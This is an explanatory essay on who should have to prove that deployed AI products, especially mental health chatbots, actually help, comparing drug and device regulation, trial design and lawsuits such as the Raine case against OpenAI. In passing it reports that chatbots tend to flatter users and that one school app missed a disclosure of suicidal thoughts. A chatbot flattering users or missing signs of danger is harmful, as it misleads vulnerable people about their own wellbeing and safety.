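# Who should bear the burden of proof for the claimed benefits of deployed AI

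## What a burden of proof is and how it falls on AI products

A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim. Whoever bears it loses if they don't supply that evidence. The idea is a legal one, but it matters wherever people have to act before anyone knows the facts, as they now do with AI products. Companies sell or give away chatbots for emotional support and teaching, and say that these chatbots help. Regulators, schools, courts and users disagree about who should have to show whether they do.

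Two American cases illustrate how differently the burden of proof can fall. Lyra Health (2025), which provides mental health care through employers, introduced a chatbot that October for people with burnout, poor sleep or stress, and called it "clinical-grade" AI. In the announcement, the company cited 23 peer-reviewed studies of the care it provides but no trial of the chatbot. The following May, Lyra Health (2026) moved the chatbot from a pilot to general release and promised that every update was "safe and proven", again without citing a trial.

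The family of Adam Raine, a California student who died by suicide at 16, has to prove much more, including that ChatGPT caused the injury. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in August 2025 they sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. OpenAI replied that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A San Francisco judge then coordinated the case with twelve others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT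 product liability cases* (2026) shows that a year after the family filed, the court had got only as far as approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

### The products and their users

ChatGPT, like Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose chatbot, which answers questions on almost anything and isn't sold for any single task. Lyra's chatbot is purpose-built, meaning the company designed it and offers it for one job. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, had authorised no chatbot of either kind for mental health care by November 2026, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the office that audits the US government for Congress. The briefing also lists unproven effectiveness among the open problems.

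Even so, about half of American adults (49%) now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of the 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 it surveyed had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide. The share was 13.1% a year before, and it now roughly equals the share who had received counselling from a professional. Among adults, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, put the share using chatbots for mental health at 16% over the past year, with 28% among those under 30 and 30% among people without health insurance.

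An English survey found a much lower rate. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students used chatbots for that purpose. Differences in country and age probably explain part of the gap. Question wording may explain more of it, since many teenagers who ask a chatbot what to do after an argument with a friend would not call that mental health support.

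The figures for schools are less complete. Alongside, a well-being app with a chatbot for grades 4 to 12, reaches more than 100,000 students in 19 states, according to *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for children. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 had tried an AI chatbot by March 2026. That figure includes any use, at home or in class, so the share who had learnt with one is at most 67% and may be lower.

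### Burden, standard and default

People who argue about the burden of proof often treat three questions as one: who must provide the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens until they provide it.

Strictly, the burden of proof concerns only who must prove a claim, while the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In most American civil cases the plaintiff has the burden and must meet it "by a preponderance of evidence", as the encyclopedia entry *Burden of Proof* puts it, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. Prosecutors in criminal cases must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) also divides the burden in two. A party must first produce the small amount of evidence needed to put the question to a jury, and must then persuade the jury, which takes more. Similarly, outside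 court, a company with one small pilot study has produced evidence for its claim but may not have persuaded a sceptical buyer.

The default is what happens until someone proves the claim, such as free sale or no sale. It gets the least attention but can matter most. Suppose two countries require chatbot makers to run the same trial, one before launch and the other within three years after it. The burden and standard of proof are the same in both, but people in the first country must wait for the trial to finish before they can use the product, while people in the second could use it for three years before anyone knows whether it works.

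The textbook *Understanding Evidence* (2018) gives three considerations for deciding who should bear a burden of proof: policy, possession of the evidence, and probabilities. The default rule is that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims. With AI products, the company holds the chat logs and the internal test results, and the textbook also quotes a rule of fairness that a litigant does not ordinarily have to establish facts that only the opponent knows. On that basis, companies would bear the burden of proof for both benefits and harms, whereas the default rule requires a family that sues to prove harm.

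### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule will sometimes let in a product that does not work and keep out one that does. A stricter standard keeps more useless products off the market but also delays or blocks more good ones, and only better evidence reduces both mistakes.

Keeping out something good is easier to overlook than letting in something bad, because nobody can name the people a missing treatment would have cured. In one well-known case, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and dismissed the theory that a bacterium caused them. The theory's proponents ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default therapy until 1994. Course material on FutureLearn, an online teaching platform, quotes the judgment that the profession had placed too heavy a burden of proof on the bacterial theory.

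The standard of proof should depend on how the damage done by a product that fails compares with the good done by one that works. Let p be the probability that a product works, B the good it does if it works, and H the damage it does if it doesn't (wasted money, or proper care that people put off). Allowing the product is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means p must be greater than H / (H + B). If H and B are equal, the threshold is one half, the same as the standard in civil courts. If H is nine times B, the threshold is 90%.

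Much of the disagreement about mental health chatbots is about the size of B and H. In *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025) want companies to show that their products are safe and give evidence-based advice. They add that withholding such tools may be riskier than offering them, and quote a patient whose alternative is no care at all. They work for Unmind, which makes one of these chatbots. Common Sense Media worries, by contrast, that a teenager who trusts an app because of its clinical language may look for less help elsewhere when the app fails.

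Surveys of users cannot show whether chatbots replace other help or reach people who would otherwise have none, because they cannot measure what the same people would have done without a chatbot. Dolan reports that nearly all the English students who used chatbots for support were also getting help from friends, family or services, which fits neither possibility very well. KFF found that 42% of American adults who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a professional.

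People also disagree about whether to do this calculation at all. In the expert interviews for *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026), most participants with backgrounds in medicine, health policy or health technology accepted that benefits for many users can justify severe risks for a few. Another participant objected to weighing benefits and risks only across a whole population, and cited the suicide of a child who had used Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Anyone who shares that objection will also object to the formula above, because it weighs one person's gain against another person's death.

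### What a randomised trial measures

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a product or a comparator, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the product, after allowing for luck. The comparator is whatever the other group gets, such as a place on a waiting list, usual care or ordinary teaching.

In an invented example, 200 people with low mood average 14 points on a depression scale where higher is worse. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to a chatbot and 100 to a waiting list. Eight weeks later, the chatbot group averages 10 and the waiting list 12. People on the waiting list improved by 2 points without a chatbot, as people often do, so only 2 of the chatbot group's 4 points of improvement can be credited to the product, though an advertiser could truthfully say that users improved by 4. To compare this 2-point difference with results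 from trials that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the effect size is 2 / 5 = 0.4, and the average chatbot user ends up better off than about two thirds of the waiting list.

If the trial compares the chatbot with a self-help workbook instead of a waiting list, and the workbook's readers average 10.5, the effect size drops to 0.1 even though the chatbot's users do exactly as well as before. The smaller effect also takes a larger trial to detect. A trial needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, and about 1,600 to have the same chance of detecting 0.1. Whoever chooses the comparator therefore sets much of the standard of proof.

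The choice of comparison matters in practice. Common Sense Media describes a 2024 trial of Wysa, a support app with more than six million users, in 68 people with chronic diseases. Depression and anxiety fell over four weeks in the Wysa group but not in a group that got nothing. In what the same assessment calls the strongest head-to-head comparison, users of a purpose-built AI chatbot improved less than users of ELIZA, a decades-old conversation program without AI.

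### Four things a seller may have to show

"It works" can mean that a product functions, that people use it, that it is safe, or that it improves the outcome the seller claims. Sellers often have good evidence for one of these and treat it as evidence for another.

A support chatbot functions if it does what its designers intended, such as giving advice in line with a recognised therapy. Many claims of clinical grounding are claims that a product functions in this sense. Slingshot AI, the maker of a chatbot named Ash, quoted an adviser who called it an intervention "trained to deliver high-quality, evidence-based therapy". The evidence concerns the therapy. When Ash launched in July 2025, researchers had begun to test similar tools, but their studies did not include Ash (Tech Brew, 2025). The criteria that Parks and colleagues propose are similarly limited. They apply to a chatbot's responses,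 so a product could meet them all without anyone measuring whether its users get better.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a claimed benefit should count only as far as the evidence supports the inference on which it depends. Their example is software that can accurately detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the eye. A clinic still needs separate evidence before it lets the software guide referrals.

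Heavy use does not establish benefit. Sonar, a service in which human coaches text with students and AI suggests replies, says that 72% of its young users stay engaged for 30 days or more. As of May 2026, the service had no peer-reviewed study supporting it, according to Common Sense Media, though the company was discussing randomised trials with academics. Satisfaction is also weak evidence. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all users find the information helpful, and 92% of the young users in the RAND survey said the same of mental health advice. The RAND researchers warn that this result may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people.

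Safety needs its own evidence. Alongside earned a "low" risk rating from Common Sense Media because it alerts school staff when a student seems to be in danger. Even so, during testing it labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". And safety says nothing about benefit, since a harmless app can be a useless one. (The reverse holds as well: an app that helps on average can still do serious harm to a few.)

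Students who used Alongside reported slightly less distress after one month. After three months the reduction was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers found almost no change in depression, anxiety or loneliness. They compared students only with their own earlier scores, so even the one-month improvement might have happened without the app. Slingshot's later study of Ash had no comparison group either. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, written by a consultant to the company, concedes that such a study cannot show that Ash caused any improvement.

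### The alleged asymmetry, and seven answers

Together, the Lyra and Raine cases suggest that it is easier to claim an AI product's benefits than to prove its harms. Common Sense Media says any company can describe its product as therapy "with no regulatory consequence". By contrast, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, find that people who sue over AI often cannot justify access to a company's models and logs without information that only the access would give them.

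So far, though, the asymmetry is only an allegation. The remark about regulatory consequences is too strong. Fortune (2025) had already reported that Illinois and Nevada ban products that claim to provide mental health treatment, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada, and that the app maker Earkick had backed away from therapy and medical terms. Courts also require proof from nearly every plaintiff, whatever the product, because the plaintiff is asking them to take money from someone. Even a fair rule may require different evidence for an average benefit across thousands of users than for the cause of one death, because they are different kinds of facts.

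Seven positions compete over who should prove what:

- Makers should prove benefit before sale, as drug makers must, and stay off the market until they do.
- Makers should supply proof in proportion to a product's risk and its intended use (the purpose they give it through labels, advertising and design), as device makers must.
- Sellers should be free to sell, and should need evidence only for what they advertise.
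- Schools should demand proof before they buy, whatever the law lets companies sell.
- Governments should bar some uses, such as therapy by chatbot, until someone shows their worth.
- Critics should have to prove harm first, and products should stay freely available until they succeed.
- Regulators should allow release for a limited time, on condition that the seller gathers the proof while people use the product.

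## The case for proving benefit before sale, as drug makers must

A company that sells an AI product earns money from it, decides how it works and can pay for a trial before launch, while its users can do none of this. People who want AI companies to meet the standard for drug makers conclude that the company should have to prove the product's benefit before selling it.

Neuhaus, Oreopoulos and Kane (2018), in *How Do We Know If Ed Tech Even Works?*, made a version of this case for educational software, years before chatbots reached classrooms. They modeled it on the 1962 law that made American drug makers test their products rigorously before sale. Schools, by contrast, were spending an estimated $8.3 billion a year on software, and in a survey of more than 500 school and district leaders, only 11% of those who chose the products demanded peer-reviewed research. When developers wrongly believe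 that their products help, they wrote, children suffer. Still, they wanted school districts to insist on evidence, which is a milder remedy than the drug law, and did not ask Congress to keep untested software off the market.

In November 2025, several groups told the committee that advises the FDA on digital health that chatbots should be proven beneficial before sale. Abrams, speaking for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, asked for randomised trials with enough participants and a demanding comparator. He also wanted the FDA to put therapy chatbots in its highest-risk class of devices by default. Craven (2025), in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*, reports that Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that regulators must put responsibility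 back on developers before the products reach the market. *Paranoid Android*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, reports that some committee members agreed and wanted developers to run studies before launch that show whether a tool improves symptoms.

### The laws of 1938 and 1962

American drug law required companies to show that new drugs were safe 24 years before it required them to show that the drugs worked. In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Companies still did not generally have to show that the drug worked. If the FDA thought a claim was false, it had to take enforcement action against the seller.

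The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes one exception. When a new drug claimed to treat a deadly condition that already had an effective treatment, the agency sometimes demanded proof that the new drug worked, because taking a worthless drug in place of a proven one is unsafe. The same reasoning applies to Common Sense Media's worry about teenagers who trust an app and look for less help elsewhere.

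The 1962 law grew out of Senate hearings on drug prices, but a safety disaster built support for it. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug in the US because the company's evidence was inadequate. Congress then dropped the price controls from the bill and required "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective as well as safe.

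The 1962 law also reversed the default. Under the 1938 law, a company's application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Since 1962 the FDA has had to approve each new drug, so a company can't sell one if the FDA hasn't answered its application.

Many proposals to apply this system to AI resemble the 1938 law more than the 1962 one, in that a product could pass review without helping anyone. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced AI systems seek approval, and focuses on national security, individual rights and the risks of AI. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, want scientists to evaluate general-purpose chatbots before release, as they would a medical device, but for adverse effects on public health.

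### What a drug maker has to show

Drug companies usually test a new drug in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give it to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn which doses people can tolerate. In phase 2, they look for signs of an effect in patients and narrow down the dose. Phase 3 trials are larger, compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment, and provide the main evidence for the company's approval application.

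The law defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The control has to rule out natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) adds that the effect must matter to patients. A very large trial can detect a difference too small for anyone to notice, such as the half-point gap between the chatbot and the workbook in the earlier example, and the FDA could still decide that the difference doesn't matter to patients.

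Approval covers only the uses on the label. A company with good evidence that its drug helps depressed adults can't advertise it for anxious children. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, and may want a larger and more certain benefit from a riskier drug, much as the threshold H / (H + B) rises with H.

The agency does relax the standard for severe conditions that lack a good treatment, because these patients would often rather get a drug sooner than wait for greater certainty. This partly answers Parks and colleagues' argument that some people's only alternative to a chatbot is no care. Under the drug model, a regulator could accept weaker evidence of benefit for those people, but the company would still have to produce substantial evidence.

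### One trial or two

For decades, the FDA normally expected two successful trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", and the agency increasingly did so for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 FDA Commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, then a senior official, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial with confirmatory evidence was now the default, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. Former FDA officials criticised how the agency made the change (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

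The draft guidance, which followed in June, sets more conditions than the announcement might suggest. A company can combine one ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which would generally come from trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. If its only confirmatory evidence is early-phase results, the trial must be "highly persuasive", with an outcome that matters, a broad range of patients, consistent results and little missing data. FDA staff may still recommend a second trial, for example when the first left out age groups who would take the drug. The draft is not binding, and Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) gives 22 September 2026 as the deadline for comments.

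Even Makary and Prasad grant that a second trial has a strong theoretical basis as a guard against false positives, according to BioSpace's *It's Official*. Researchers commonly test at a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a drug with no effect will pass by luck in 1 in 40 trials. If two trials are independent, it will pass both 1 time in 1,600 (40 × 40).

The chance that an approved product is useless also depends on what share of the products entering trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 products, of which 100 work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With one trial, 80 working products pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones, so more than a fifth of the products that pass are useless. With two trials, 64 working products pass and, on average, fewer than one useless product. The second trial keeps 16 working products off the market, along with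 nearly all the useless ones that passed the first. But if half of the 1,000 products work, only about 3% of those that pass a single trial are useless, and a second trial adds much less.

The FDA reasons similarly. When there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work, for instance because its mechanism is poorly understood, the agency warns that a single trial at the usual level may not be enough. Support chatbots may be a similar case. Torous and Cipriani (2025), in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, leave open whether chatbots are effective at therapy or whether some people simply feel better from talking to any chatbot.

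The 1-in-40 figure also depends on the company choosing its main outcome in advance. If it measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless product, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The FDA therefore wants companies to specify the main analysis beforehand, and considers all the relevant trials rather than only the successful ones. Two identical trials can share a flaw, which weakens the 1-in-1,600 figure, so the agency may find two trials with different designs more persuasive than an exact repeat.

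### The Drug Efficacy Study

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, which led to something close to an experiment on how reliable sellers' claims are. About 4,000 drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962 were still on the market. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether they worked. Over three years, thirty panels of six experts reviewed the evidence that companies submitted for about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 uses, and rated each use as effective, ineffective or somewhere in between.

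According to the FDA, the panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, and 40% of the uses fell short of "effective". After further data, new trials, hearings and lawsuits, the agency concluded that about a third of the drugs approved in those years were ineffective.

Most of these drugs worked for something, but few did everything their labels claimed. Combining the panels' ratings with the FDA's later decisions is slightly imprecise, but the gap between one third and 88% is too wide for that to change the conclusion. The usual fault was claiming that a drug that worked for one condition also worked for others. A chatbot company can easily do the same. For instance, a good trial of Lyra's chatbot in people who sleep badly would not show that it helps with burnout or stress.

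The 40% comes from panels that judged files and did not run trials, so a use could fall short because nobody had studied it properly, and some of those claims may have been true. But the companies stood to lose their products, so they had every reason to send in their best evidence.

If a marketed claim has roughly a 60% chance of holding up, then by the earlier formula, allowing a product on the seller's word is the better choice as long as a useless product does less than one and a half times as much damage as a working one does good. That might be true of an app for mild stress, but it is much harder to believe of a chatbot that treats major depression. No one knows whether 60% is the right figure for AI products. Drug makers had less reason to run good trials before 1962 than they do now, but that period also produced many drugs with large and obvious effects, which conversation rarely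 has.

The FDA had finished 98% of the study's follow-up by 1984, 22 years after the law passed. Once a product is on sale, its maker has revenue to defend and can afford lawyers, so a regulator that asks for proof afterwards may wait a long time to get it.

### How far a chatbot resembles a drug

A drug is a fixed molecule sold to treat a named condition, but most chatbots keep changing and their makers name no condition. Jacobson, in *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, told the FDA's advisers that models improve within months, so any chatbot that passed a product-by-product review would be obsolete on release. He would prefer the FDA to review the organisation that makes the chatbot. Jacobson led the development of Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot, and has an interest in how such products are regulated, but the timing problem is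 real. A second large drug trial typically adds two to four years, according to Gibson Dunn. Even a much shorter chatbot trial could end after the version it tested had been replaced.

Under drug law, a company that changes a drug's dose or form can often rely on the old trials if it shows that the new version reaches similar levels in the body. Chatbots have no accepted equivalent of this test. Experts could rate an updated chatbot's replies, but someone would first have to show that better ratings correlate with better outcomes for users.

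Jacobson's early attempts suggest why changes need some kind of test. His team first trained a model on posts from peer-support forums, and it learnt to reinforce depressive talk. The team then tried transcripts of real psychotherapy, and experts judged fewer than 15% of the replies clinically appropriate. The figure rose above 85% only when the team used dialogues that clinicians had written for the purpose. Both failed ideas sound reasonable, and a company in a hurry might have launched either.

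A chatbot is also harder to test fairly than a drug. Patients in a drug trial take identical-looking pills and don't know which group they are in, but people in a chatbot trial can usually tell. Since they often rate their own mood, their expectations can affect the result. Torous and Cipriani mention one possible remedy, a "digital placebo" such as a chatbot that discusses the weather. They give little weight to trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list, so a company could get a good result from such a trial, even a randomised one, and still fall short of what the FDA would want for a drug.

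Named conditions pose a deeper difficulty because drug law requires a company to prove what it claims. In Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, one writer argues that mental health chatbots offer general coping skills and do not claim to treat any disease, so the costs of review before sale are unjustified. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) says that many developers choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid review, but that people use the products as mental health tools whatever the label. Both accounts can be true. The makers of ChatGPT or Gemini could sell a product for no stated purpose and so have nothing to prove, even if millions of people used it as a therapist. Jacobson fears that strict review would then burden only the developers who are open about their aims.

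### Woebot and the cost of proof

Woebot's closure is the usual example of the harm such review can do. Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. It launched in 2017, and in 2021 the FDA gave its maker's product for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up the review of promising devices (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The company retired the app on 30 June 2025. Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), in STAT's health technology newsletter, reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She also said that Woebot wanted to add large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but that the FDA had given no guidance on how to test products built on them.

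This is one founder's explanation of why her product shut down, and she could be expected to stress the regulator's part. But she makes two separate complaints, which deserve different answers.

The complaint about cost does not show that the test was unnecessary. A trial costs about the same whether or not the product works, so nobody can judge the product from the company's inability to pay for one. If the company skips the trial, the risk passes to its users, who have less information and less money. Abrams did not mention Woebot, but he told the FDA's advisers that the agency's main job is to judge whether devices are safe and effective, and that helping innovation is a job for others, such as universities and manufacturers. Neuhaus and colleagues call it a "misperception" that evaluations of educational software are too expensive or too slow, because schools already collect much of the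 data.

A company can also fail to run a controlled trial that it could afford. Slingshot AI raised $93 million, and its study of Ash had 300 users, according to ClearHealthCosts, a news site about health prices. That was enough people for a randomised trial that could detect an effect of 0.4, but the company ran the study without a comparison group.

The cost of trials still matters to the public when it keeps out a product that works. Patents help drug makers recover what they spend on trials, but a small chatbot company may have nothing similar. (The harm from delayed approval is the main argument for putting the burden on critics instead.) A public fund for trials would ease the cost problem without moving the burden of proof, since the company would still have to stay off the market if the trial failed.

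Darcy's complaint about guidance is harder to dismiss. A company can't meet a standard that nobody has written down, and Torous and Cipriani agree that there is no clear standard for weighing the risks and benefits of AI in mental health. Anyone who wants proof before sale must therefore also ask regulators to say in advance which comparator, which outcomes and how long a follow-up would be enough.

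Woebot is also an imperfect test of the drug model. The company was seeking authorisation for a medical device, while its competitors could sell similar products as wellness apps without any authorisation. Ash launched within weeks of Woebot's closure. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new, and Aguilar reports that they would avoid the FDA this time. Drug makers can't avoid approval this way, because selling an unapproved new drug is illegal whatever they call it. To hold chatbot makers to the same rule, lawmakers would have to define which chatbots count as treatment, and a definition that covered every chatbot people confide in would also cover ChatGPT.

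## The case for matching proof to claimed use and risk, as device makers must

American law already treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and it requires more proof from the maker when the device could do more harm. Supporters of this approach think one standard for every product would be wasteful. A breathing app that doesn't work takes up a few minutes of its users' day, but a useless treatment for major depression may keep someone from getting one that works.

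By the earlier formula, if a useless breathing app does a quarter as much damage as a working one does good, the threshold is 20%, and a sensible design may be enough to meet it. If a useless depression treatment does four times as much damage as a working one does good, the threshold is 80%, which few products could reach without a trial.

There are also too many products to test each one in a trial. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* (Palmer and Schwan, 2025) puts the number of AI-based mental health apps at about 20,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. A trial needs about 200 people to detect an effect size of 0.4, so one trial per app would take about four million participants.

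Claims also affect risk, because people who think an app treats their illness may put off getting other help. A regulator that requires more proof for stronger claims is therefore also, roughly, requiring more proof for products that people will rely on more heavily.

### How intended use makes software a device

When the FDA determines a product's intended use, it can consider how the company designed and distributes the product as well as what the company says about it, according to the agency's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). An app that opens with a depression questionnaire and reaches users only through psychiatric clinics could be a device even if its advertising never mentions depression.

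In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if its maker intends it only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it has nothing to do with treating disease. The FDA has also chosen not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software that does meet the definition. For example, it requires no proof from the maker of an app that offers people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises.

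### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most of those in the lowest class need no review before sale. The rest have three main routes to market.

The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This means it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. The maker does not have to prove the device's benefit directly, and often does not need a clinical trial.

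If no earlier device is close enough, the maker can file a De Novo request. The maker must show that the benefits outweigh the risks under suitable safeguards, and the FDA then sets rules, known as special controls, for every device of that type. For existing behavioural therapy software, these include software validation, hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Later makers can use the first device as the comparison in their 510(k) notifications.

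High-risk devices need premarket approval. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, and can't rely on its similarity to another device.

Under this system, the first company into a new field carries most of the burden of proof, and its competitors benefit from its work. The first company to seek authorisation for a therapy chatbot would be in that position because it would have no authorised chatbot to compare its product with. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's advisers that 510(k) review was the wrong test for these products and that the other two routes should require randomised trials. She has a point, because two chatbots with the same purpose may answer the same person very differently if they run on different language models. A good result for one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

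The FDA relies on "valid scientific evidence" on every route, and federal regulations define this more loosely than the "substantial evidence" of drug law. It can include partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls and well-documented case histories by qualified experts, but not isolated case reports or unsupported opinion. The evidence must let experts conclude that the device will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is for. Slingshot's uncontrolled study of Ash could count as valid scientific evidence, but the FDA would probably find it insufficient.

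The FDA usually expects more evidence for mental health devices, because many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo. It describes randomised trials in which the comparison group gets a sham device identical to the real one except for its therapeutic element. Such a sham is hard to design for a chatbot. Users may guess which group they are in, and if they feel better because something responds to them warmly, an equally warm sham would contain the treatment and make the product look useless. Before designing a sham, the maker would have to specify which part of the conversation is supposed to help.

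### One chatbot, four descriptions

Suppose a company is deciding how to describe a chatbot it has built. The table applies the FDA's January guidance on low-risk products, *General Wellness* (2026), to four descriptions of the same chatbot.

| Description | Likely status | What the maker must prove to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| "A companion who is always there to talk" | Not a device | Nothing |
| "Helps you relax and manage everyday stress" | General wellness product | Nothing |
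| "Coaches good sleep habits, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | General wellness product | Nothing before sale, though the link between sleep habits and anxiety must be generally accepted |
| "Helps treat an anxiety disorder" | Device | That the chatbot is safe and effective, by one of the three routes |

The companion isn't on the FDA's list of wellness uses, but it doesn't need to be, because its maker claims no medical purpose. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as devices because young people with chronic conditions use them for mental health support.

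Stress management is on the list, so the second description depends on whether the chatbot is low risk. A product is not low risk if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that may endanger people without specific controls. The FDA gives lasers and radiation as examples of such technology, and none of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot. Much of the disagreement between the Raine family and OpenAI is about whether conversation can be dangerous in this sense. Congress put no risk test in its 2016 exclusion, so a company could also argue that a stress chatbot is not legally a device even if it turns out to be dangerous.

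The third description closely follows an FDA example, an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise. The company doesn't have to show that its chatbot improves anyone's sleep. It can name a condition if it uses the phrase "may help living well with" and if published research or professional bodies support the link between the habit and the condition.

The company can take on or avoid the duty to run a trial by changing a few words in its claim. The FDA warns that its wellness policy does not mean that a product works, and advertising law may still require evidence for the stress claim.

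Under the guidance, products also fall outside the wellness policy if their makers call them "medical or clinical grade". Lyra Health used nearly the same phrase for its chatbot in October 2025, three months before the guidance came out. But the passage appears in a discussion of wearable sensors, so the FDA may not mean it to cover chatbots.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, that treats major depressive disorder in adults who are not in therapy (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). The hypothetical patient had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software. This favours the chatbot, because a patient who would otherwise see a therapist has more to lose if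 it fails.

The FDA asked the committee what evidence it would want before the chatbot was sold and what monitoring it would want afterwards. It then asked how the answers would change if the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose depression by itself, extended it to several conditions or offered it to children.

For the prescription version, the committee wanted stronger comparators than a waiting list and as few exclusions as possible, so that participants would resemble real patients. It wanted researchers to measure how well people function in daily life as well as their scores on a depression questionnaire. It also wanted clinicians to supervise the chatbot at first, and it wanted to know how often the chatbot misses a sign of danger.

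A trial of ordinary size can't answer that last question well. If 400 people use the chatbot and one in 100 has a crisis, researchers will see about four crises. A chatbot that misses half of all crises would catch all four about 6% of the time. This is a good reason to keep collecting data after sale, as the committee also recommended. Members wanted makers to track the same kinds of outcome as in the trials, along with overuse and any decline in performance as the underlying model changes.

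The members were much more cautious about sale without a prescription, and would consider it only for mild depression. They discussed requiring long trials, run by independent investigators, to show that the chatbot does as well alone as with human involvement. If the two versions are equally good and researchers accept a shortfall of up to 0.2 standard deviations, such a trial needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of success. That is nearly four times as many as a trial needs to detect a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations over a comparator. For children, members wanted large trials run by specialists, and they were very uncomfortable with any use without a clinician.

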